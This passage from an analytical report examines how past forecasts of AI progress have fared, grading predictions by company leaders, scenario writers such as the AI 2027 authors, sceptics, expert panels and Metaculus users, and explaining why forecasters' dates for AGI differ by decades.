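Cotra notes that her figure of ten is close to the uplift of about twelve that Anthropic's staff informally report, but this is weak support. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, it found that the results provided little evidence because of the small sample, the way the company had framed the questions and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed. Developers in METR's 2025 experiment believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually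 made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written when Anthropic was reporting a figure of four, considers it very unlikely that the true uplift was that high. Kokotajlo's estimate in August was half the staff figure from April. Halving twelve gives six, which is at least as close to the table's central value as twelve is to ten.

A tenfold uplift is also in tension with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement. By Amdahl's law, an uplift that large means people do at most a tenth of their former work per result, even if AI does the rest instantly. Both can be true if researchers need very little time for those important parts, or if AI helps them do those parts much faster. A threefold to sixfold uplift fits METR's finding better and would still be a very large change from a year earlier.

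### Faults the models share

In each of these calculations, an error in one poorly known number can outweigh careful estimates of all the others. For Cotra in 2020, that number was algorithmic progress. For the first AI Futures model, it was the assumption that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. In the uplift method, it is current uplift. Kokotajlo's value of 2 gave May 2028, but the same formula gives September 2027 if uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's staff said in April, and May 2029 if it was 1.2, the high end of the range from METR's latest experiment. Giving such numbers a range, as Hobbhahn recommended, helps but isn't enough. The August model used ranges throughout and still gave less than a 4% chance to what METR then reported.

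Another weakness is in how the models infer a milestone from a measurement. Time horizons are measurable, but Jurkovic's and Lifland's estimates of the horizon a superhuman coder would need differed by a factor of eighty. In August, the AI Futures team doubted that any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, which is partly why they turned to uplift. Anthropic's index has the same problem, because it covers well-specified tasks and its benchmarks are increasingly saturated. A company needs more than high scores on such tasks to replace its researchers.

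Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI's effect on its own development. Cotra left it out in 2020. Tom Davidson added it in 2023, which moved the median about ten years earlier, to 2043. With Epoch's growth rates, Davidson's version gives 2030. The AI Futures Project later judged that it had overestimated the effect in April 2025, and it apparently underestimated the effect in August 2026.

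This feedback is hard to forecast because small differences in today's speed-up lead to large differences later. In one version of their November analysis, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. The part above 1 therefore grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it grew by the same factor over the next six months, the speed-up would reach about 3.5 times by May 2027. If the November figure was instead 1.3, as the estimate for all developers implies, the same extrapolation gives about 1.5.

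## How have company leaders, scenario writers and sceptics done?

Most public predictions about AI come without a model or a probability. They are made in interviews or blog posts, sometimes with a date, and people later argue about whether they came true. Scoring them fairly requires checking the exact wording and any deadline, and judging optimists and sceptics by the same standard.

### Ninety percent of the code

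On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that in three to six months the world would reach the point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The deadline for the first claim was September 2025, and the second had a more tentative deadline of March 2026.

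Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all code written anywhere, and on that reading he was far off. That autumn The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the true share would have to be more than double the higher estimate for the forecast to be right.

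The most generous reading of the prediction is that it applied only to Anthropic. According to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from October 2025, AI was then writing about half of the code that the company's engineers merged, and 90% only on a minority of teams. Including throwaway scripts would bring the share closer to 90%. Amodei nevertheless told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly.

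Redwood took "three to six months" to imply roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, leaving 35% for what actually happened. It guessed that its own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit. A forecaster beats a rival by one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the rival's probability, so Amodei's loss on this single question was modest. Redwood was more worried that Amodei had said the prediction came true when it apparently hadn't.

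AI's share of the code kept rising. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, said he had written no code himself for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines came from other software. Its leaders put the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included. Eight months after the deadline, Claude's share of merged code had still not clearly reached 90%.

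Even if Amodei's forecast had been correct, it would have meant less than many people assumed. In the same answer, he said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it, and that AI would make them more productive in the meantime. Counting lines of code also exaggerates the gain. METR (2026) suggests that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person for the same function, and that it may have sped people up most on low-stakes code worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

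### Agents at work and superintelligence

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might start work that year and "materially change the output of companies" (VentureBeat, 2025). Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, soon gave examples such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this had happened. He quotes both men and reads their statements as promising agents that could take on far more complicated tasks than a chatbot.

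Newport was right about errands and office work. OpenAI released an agent for such tasks in July 2025, but it struggled to attract users. Agents did better in programming. Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $500 million by September 2025, and the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged began to rise that year after staying level for four years. Altman had written only that we "may" see the "first" agents, so one software company whose output changed is enough to make his sentence true, and hardly any outcome could have proved it false.

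Elon Musk hedged less. In 2024 he said that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades this claim as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk predicted that a digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", would arrive that year or "next year for sure". With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the best public models still fail to meet one small research organisation's standard for an employee. Taken literally, "for sure" means a probability of 100%, which receives an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring if the event doesn't happen.

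### Powerful AI by early 2027

It is too early to judge Anthropic's largest prediction. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. This system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in every way that a remote worker can, and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself. In the talk about code that same month, Amodei allowed for a later date. He was 70% or 80% confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would arrive in two, three or maybe four years. Arrival in 2028 would fit his forecast but would be later than his company predicted.

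In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. It proposed that the prediction would clearly have failed if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't automate AI research, the remote part of most other scientific research, or the large majority of remote office jobs.

Redwood also worked out checkpoints that would have to be reached on the way. These can be compared with METR's results under Redwood's rough assumption that a horizon in METR's tests is twice as long as the horizon for real engineering tasks inside an AI company.

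| Date | Engineering task that AI completes more often than not | Equivalent METR horizon | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One day | 16 hours | 12 hours in February, at least 16 in April |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | 160 hours | About 40 hours in November |
| September 2026 | Many months | Over 1,000 hours | Not reached |

Anthropic's prediction was thus roughly on schedule in spring and well behind by autumn. But Redwood itself expected slower progress than occurred. It had extrapolated METR's trend to predict time horizons of 16 hours at 50% reliability and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached both in April. AI has also met one part of Anthropic's definition of powerful AI, proving unsolved mathematical theorems, but it still cannot do most remote jobs unaided.

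### Optimistic by months, or selling something?

Todd concluded in October 2026 that company leaders were almost the only group to have been too optimistic about the previous 18 months, and only slightly. Anyone who assumed that what leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". Amodei's claim about code fits this rule, provided that it was about Anthropic. Multiplying Anthropic's two-year forecast by the same factor of one to three would put powerful AI between early 2027 and early 2031. The rule has not been tested over periods that long, because none of the long forecasts have been due for long enough.

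A less generous view is that leaders say these things to raise money. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion when it published its account of AI building AI in June 2026. Redwood also noted that Anthropic gains by exaggerating progress and by implying that its predictions were right. Jensen Huang, who sells chips to AI companies, has voiced a similar suspicion. In September 2026, two weeks after announcing the arrival of AGI, he said that AI leaders who frighten the public with "doomsday narratives" must have "ulterior reasons", according to Fortune.

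Company leaders do have a commercial motive for optimism, which explains why their errors lean that way. It doesn't explain why the superforecasters, who had nothing to sell, were much further off on mathematics and revenue, though closer on jobs. Leaders also know about their companies' unreleased models, and can partly make their predictions come true by telling their own engineers to use AI for everything.

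The financial motive seems more useful as a warning about how leaders describe the present. Amodei's forecast missed by months, as honest forecasts can, but he also said it had come true when he was in a position to check that it had not. In an early 2026 interview with Patel, he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin may be fair for a ten-year trend, but a six-month forecast can hardly fail if it is allowed an extra year or two.

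### A story about 2026, written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. He did not expect every detail to come true. A story with 35 independent claims, each 90% likely, has only about a 2.5% chance of being right on all of them, so it makes more sense to count how many of the claims came true.

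In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo early in the last year it covers and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". The table lists the main predictions, with outcomes up to December.

| Prediction | Year in the story | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs cost over $100 million | 2023 | Right |
| The US restricts chip exports to China | 2024 | Happened in 2022 |
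| The chip shortage eases | 2024 | It got worse |
| AI propaganda spreads widely | 2024 onwards | Much weaker than predicted, as far as anyone can tell |
| Developers improve answers by letting models work longer | 2025 | Right |
| AI learns to act as an agent by playing games such as Diplomacy | 2025 | Agents arrived, but developers trained them on code, mathematics and web research |
| AI assistants become useful | 2026 | Broadly right |
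| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | 2026 | Too low, at more than a billion |
| AI has no visible effect on economic growth | 2026 | Broadly right |
| No self-driving cars | 2026 | Wrong in several US cities |
| Political camps live on separate, AI-filtered internets | 2026 | Wrong |

Kokotajlo's best predictions were about how the technology would develop. He foresaw that models would write "notes to self" before answering, and that developers would combine several models into "bureaucracies", now called agent scaffolds, in which the models check each other's work. He reached these ideas by asking what the obvious next step would be once text prediction worked, and admits to some luck with the exact years. His worst errors were about politics and how fast companies could build chip factories.

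In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), an independent grader scored the story's claims for its first three years. The yearly counts add up to 19 correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous and seven wrong. That is 54% correct, or 67% if each partly correct or ambiguous claim counts as half. The share of fully correct claims fell from seven in nine for 2022 to five in ten for 2023 and seven in sixteen for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the last. The percentages are rough because the grader took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition.

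Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists some exceptions. Its author, Scott Alexander, was by then writing a new scenario with Kokotajlo, which gave him a reason to judge the earlier work favourably. People also reread Kokotajlo's essay because its predictions turned out well. Stories about the 2020s that turned out wrong are mostly forgotten, and nobody has counted them.

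### How fast is reality compared with AI 2027?

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a new scenario in which AI automates all coding and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. That was their single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, and they added a note saying so in November 2025. If superintelligence does not arrive by the end of 2027, the scenario will not have come true, but that would not prove their forecasts wrong.

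To grade the scenario before then, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the story. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

pace = months the scenario allowed for a change / months the change really took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The leading company in the scenario reached $500 billion two months later, in June, while OpenAI took six months, until October. Its valuation therefore grew at about a third of the predicted pace. When a predicted level hasn't yet been reached, a grader can instead divide the actual progress by the predicted progress. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. That was a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted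 pace. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion for OpenAI compared with a predicted $18 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo then averaged the results and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress had mostly kept up with the forecast, so a simple average of all 15 was 75% and the median was 84%. They preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power wouldn't count for nearly half the result. This seems reasonable, and it made their own forecast look less accurate.

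Some of the grades are shaky. For METR's 80% time horizon, the pace was 1.04 compared with a typical run of the project's model, but only 0.66 compared with the curve on a graph the project had shared, which contained an error. The grade for uplift was very low because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting uplift, as one of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts. Suppose the team first thought uplift was 1.3 in April 2025, and now thinks it was 1.1 then and is 1.3 today. Uplift has grown, but the pace measured from the old starting point is zero.

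In July 2026 they raised the overall estimate to about 75%, and in August the project gave a range of 70% to 90%. Revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. But the August grading also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one for SWE-bench, so part of the improvement may come from grading a different set of predictions. The scenario again did worse on politics. It predicted that China would merge its main AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which apparently hadn't happened.

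The scenario has AI progress from automated coding to superintelligence between the start and end of 2027, 21 and 33 months after its publication. Dividing those intervals by a pace of 65% gives 32 and 51 months, so the change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Both estimates assume that the same pace applies to everything, including events that have not happened yet. Even if a company's revenue matched the scenario exactly, AI might not go on to improve itself as quickly as the scenario predicts.

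### What the sceptics predicted

Gary Marcus's most successful prediction was about a set of tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet on what AI could do in 2027. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them in 2025. Taylor grades this as correct and thinks AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, a reading comprehension test. The prediction had a number and a deadline, and it went against much of what people in the industry were saying.

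Marcus's worst prediction is about mathematics. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make major advances there, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy", according to Todd. About 14 months later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Schmidt had also said in 2025 that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year, so a strict grader might say his timing was slightly too early. But calling a prediction "pure fantasy" usually means more than that it is a few months early.

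Sceptics who expect progress to stall seldom say when, which makes their forecasts hard to score. In 2025 François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning, suggested 2026, with a question mark, as the year the AI bubble would burst. It hadn't burst by early December, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between January and August. Even a crash in share prices would not have shown that the technology had stopped improving. Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away can't be scored until the 2030s. Another writer in Taylor's collection, Taylor G. Lunt, predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. METR's findings at Anthropic make that look doubtful, but they cover only one company.

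Marcus and Newport were both right that agents in 2025 were too unreliable to take over whole jobs. Others predicted the opposite with great confidence, including a popular commentator who said an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Sceptics who expected slow adoption have also done well so far, though it is usually safe to predict that a dramatic change won't happen by the end of the year. Sceptics did badly when they predicted which intellectual problems AI could solve, rather than what companies would get done with it.

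### How the grader changes the verdict

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September and found only one correct, a prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included forecasts by Amodei, Altman and Musk. Todd looked at leaders' claims over a similar period and found them only a little optimistic. Both verdicts can be right, because Todd considered how late the leaders were, whereas the Ledger counts any forecast that comes true late as a miss.

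It matters just as much whether the grader looks at the whole economy or at the company where AI has had the most effect.

| Prediction | On time, across the economy | On time, at the most favourable company | Within one extra year, at the most favourable company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | Missed | Missed | Close, or met if scripts count |
| Agents change companies' output (Altman) | Missed | Met, in software | Met, in software |
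| AI is smarter than any single human (Musk) | Missed | Missed | Not met by early December |

The second column seems closest to what Amodei and Altman said, since neither claimed that the whole economy would change by the deadline. But most of their listeners were not Anthropic engineers, and the first column was the useful one for somebody deciding whether to hire programmers in 2025.

The choice of predictions can matter more than both of these decisions. The Ledger collects the "loudest" forecasts, which tend to be the most extreme, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Taylor warns of a similar bias in her own collection, where most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI.

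Success rates are harder to interpret when forecasters choose and grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, publishes about ten predictions each year and grades them the following year. Of its ten for the past year, it counted two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. That is a success rate of 20% if partial hits count for nothing and 45% if each counts for half. For the 69 predictions graded since 2018, the two rates are 48% and 57%. The report's editors advise readers to treat the partial hits "with appropriate suspicion".

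## Why do forecasters with the same evidence still differ by decades?

Forecasts made in 2026 for AI that can do nearly all intellectual work range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Timing explains some of the spread, because the expert panel answered in April and May, months before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. But timing can't explain why Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed, because Patel (2026) interviewed them together in late November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

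### The forecasts side by side

Patel had changed sides on this question two weeks earlier. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives an even shorter timeline, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Metaculus users forecast two versions of AGI, and both median dates are well before the panel's.

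| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050, middle half 2039 to 2065 |
| Expert panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, an easier set of tests | Median September 2027 |
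| Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | General AI, including robotics | Median November 2030, middle half March 2028 to October 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
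| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Adjusted for the 80%, the experts' answers imply that the chance of AGI is roughly 20% by 2039, 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they come from treating different people's medians as if they were one person's views.

Erdil gives about the same 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. He was more cautious than Kokotajlo in their conversation, but he expects much faster progress than the typical expert on the panel. For 2027, he predicted AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

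### Forecasting a vote

The panel's AGI question is about a future vote by the panel itself. A vote has a clear result even when people disagree about what the definition means, so researchers can eventually score the answers. But a panelist who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks the other panelists will take five years to accept it should answer 2050.

An earlier question of this kind produced the 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030, a predicted share of panelists that the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a probability. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the difference matters. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks the panel is 90% likely to report rapid progress if it happens,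 and 20% likely to report it even if it doesn't. The chance that the panel reports it is then:

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

The survey question called for neither figure, and the best answer to it depends on the scoring rule. One superforecaster admitted to answering the wrong question, and titotal suspects that many others did too, because the question was three and a half pages long.

The institute defended asking about the panel, since nobody can objectively score an expert's private opinion of how fast progress was. titotal would ask for that opinion too, alongside questions that researchers can score. Bouchard also complained that even the slowest of the three scenarios had household robots loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. An expert who expected less had no suitable answer.

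These objections apply less to the 2050 date. It depends on a majority vote, so the 80% is a probability, and a delay in recognising AGI would probably add years rather than decades.

### How far each disagreement can move a date

Sometimes the choice of milestone explains nearly all of the difference between forecasts. Metaculus's two medians are just over three years apart, and a change of milestone moved the AI researchers' survey date by 69 years. However, Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Forecasters have also disagreed widely under the same definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using Metaculus's harder definition gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours. Metaculus users now give a 25% chance by March 2028, though they have seen four more years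 of progress.

Forecasters also disagree about whether gains on well-specified tasks will carry over to messy work. Suppose agents' time horizons are a thousand times shorter on messy work than on METR's software tasks. Closing that gap takes ten doublings, which adds only about three and a half years if the messy-work horizon also doubles every 4.3 months. To expect a delay of decades, a forecaster has to believe that agents improve much more slowly at messy work. If their horizon on it doubled every two years, the same ten doublings would take twenty years.

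Erdil and Kokotajlo differ most about whether AI will speed up its own development. In a "software-only singularity", AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI, and this loop keeps accelerating progress without extra chips or new data from the outside world. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

A difference of that size can move a median by more than a decade. In a simple model, the feedback produces full automation by the start of 2029 if it works, and otherwise the date is equally likely to be anywhere in the following thirty years.

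| Chance that the feedback works | Median date for full automation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2042 |
| 20% | 2040 |
| 35% | Late 2035 |
| 50% | Start of 2029 |

With a figure of thirty years, a 20% chance of the feedback gives Erdil's median. Someone who agreed with him about everything else but gave the feedback a 50% chance would have a median eleven years earlier. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different. The gap between two medians can therefore make a moderate disagreement look much larger than it is.

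Historical data don't settle the matter either. The economist Karthik Tadepalli models two kinds of AI progress in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (GovAI, October 2026). More capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient AI gets more research out of each unit of computing power. A self-sustaining acceleration needs enough of both, and occurred in 49% of his simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency improves.

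Shortages of computing power or data could stop the feedback early. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses algorithms that help only at large scale. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An automated researcher with a small budget for experiments might test such an algorithm, see no benefit and discard it. According to Sarma and colleagues, some people think limits like these could put a decade or more between AI that fully automates research and AI far beyond human ability. A forecaster who agrees could expect automated AI research in 2028 and superintelligence only around 2040.

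Slow adoption affects only forecasts that require people to use the technology. The panel's definition requires a system to be on sale, but doesn't require employers to buy it. Sarma and colleagues describe a group of economic sceptics who may accept early dates for AGI but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later. Their reasons include regulation, liability, opposition from workers and the time companies need to reorganise.

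The weight a forecaster gives to base rates can matter as much as the feedback. A forecaster might give a 20% weight to a trend that leads to AGI by 2035, and 80% to a base rate under which AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each year from 2027. The median is then about 2050. Raising the trend's weight to 40% brings the median forward to about 2036, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the trend.

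### The case for a long wait

The best argument for long timelines is that people can hand many tasks to AI without automating the work those tasks belong to. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes this argument in a comment on Anthropic's graph of research automation. The graph showed Claude leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but full automation was still at zero.

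Narayanan generalizes from software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams. These teams still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users have better software. He expects the same pattern in most intellectual jobs, with AI taking over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people doing the essential work in between, which is hard to specify. People would then remain the bottleneck even if AI did 100% of the tasks.

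He also points out that science as a whole has slowed by most measures while individual researchers have become more productive. If everyone consults similar AI models, their ideas may become more alike, so more research might produce fewer discoveries.

The best reply is that AI may learn to do the work in between. Narayanan found in his own tests of open-ended research that agents are weak in creativity and judgment, but he accepts that they could soon overcome this. Kokotajlo expects other weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to "melt away" once AI automates AI research. The software example is good evidence about what current models change, but weak evidence about models that could also decide what to build. Narayanan's argument also gives no date, so it can't by itself justify a median of 2040 or 2050.

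### The case for a short wait

The best argument for short timelines accepts that AI is still bad at most jobs. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve Millennium Prize problems can't work as Patel's video editor. But Patel claims that AI research is among the few kinds of work that AI will soon do extremely well, and that better research will then fix AI's other weaknesses.

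In mathematics, AI has solved hundreds of hard problems by persistently combining known ideas from different fields, but it has shown little sign of inventing new fields. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research, because an AI company can profit from a training method without knowing why it works, while mathematicians want to understand why a result is true. Researchers already knew about attention, the transformer's main ingredient, before they published the transformer design in 2017. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that they could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI that tried thousands of combinations of known ideas might find many overlooked improvements.

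Those improvements would also apply to other tasks. Researchers developed the transformer for translation and first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, but both proved useful far more widely. Patel therefore expects automated research to achieve the equivalent of the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in a single year.

In the strongest reply, a reader, Cindy Wu, argued that before AI can improve a score, someone has to turn a vague goal into a score that a model can't cheat, and supply the data and practice environments for training. Wu considers this most of the work of building AGI.

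Patel has a good answer for some goals, because developers can measure how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered text and generated artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

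That answer is less convincing for work such as running a department or satisfying a client. None of Patel's measures directly tests such work, and agents have often failed at it while scoring highly elsewhere. Patel expects a system that learns as quickly as a person to pick up these skills too. That seems plausible, but no existing system has shown it.

### Changes of mind

Patel's forecast changed a lot in 2026. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. Patel hasn't withdrawn the 2025 objection that models can't learn on the job as people do, but now sees a reason to think the problem will be short-lived: automated researchers could solve it. Debates with others and AI's results in mathematics changed Patel's mind over about three months.

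Most people who published repeated forecasts moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. Several moved them later in 2025, then earlier again in 2026. These comparisons are rough because some people changed their definition of AGI between forecasts. Metaculus has kept its definition fixed, and its users' forecasts followed a similar path. In 2020, their median forecast for general AI was about fifty years away. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) put the median at April 2030 by February 2025. A year later it was 2033, and it has since returned to 2030.

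Metaculus forecasts for weakly general AI, the easier milestone, show that people can also revise too far. In mid-2023 forecasters expected it in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than they had expected in 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. That month passed without it, and the median forecast is now September 2027.

A careful forecaster shouldn't expect to revise a probability up or down on average, because someone who expects to raise it next month already has a reason to raise it today. This rule still allows long runs of revisions in one direction. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030, and there is a 10% chance that next year's evidence will raise this to 65%. In the other 90% of cases it should fall to 15%, because 0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 15% = 20%. Such a forecaster will usually make small revisions downward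 and occasionally a large one upward, without making a mistake.

Median dates also move later simply because time passes. If AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, each year without it would move the median one year later. This may explain part of Metaculus's move from 2030 to 2033.

An average can also make opinion look more uniform than it is. The panel's average rating of AI's future impact rose between 2025 and 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The rest moved by more than a point, with 15% raising their rating and 11% lowering it.

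The forty-year fall in Metaculus's median between 2020 and 2025 is harder to explain as ordinary learning. Probably either the 2020 forecast gave too little weight to fast progress or users reacted too slowly to new evidence. Todd made the second mistake by habitually choosing a midpoint between the old trend and the new one, because each further month at the new pace gave him a reason to revise in the same direction.

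The AI Futures Project moved its forecast later in December 2025 and earlier again in 2026. News of faster progress explains some of the second change, but the shifts also suggest that new assumptions can move a date by years without any new evidence. The uncertainty is then at least that large, and a forecaster's range should include it from the start.
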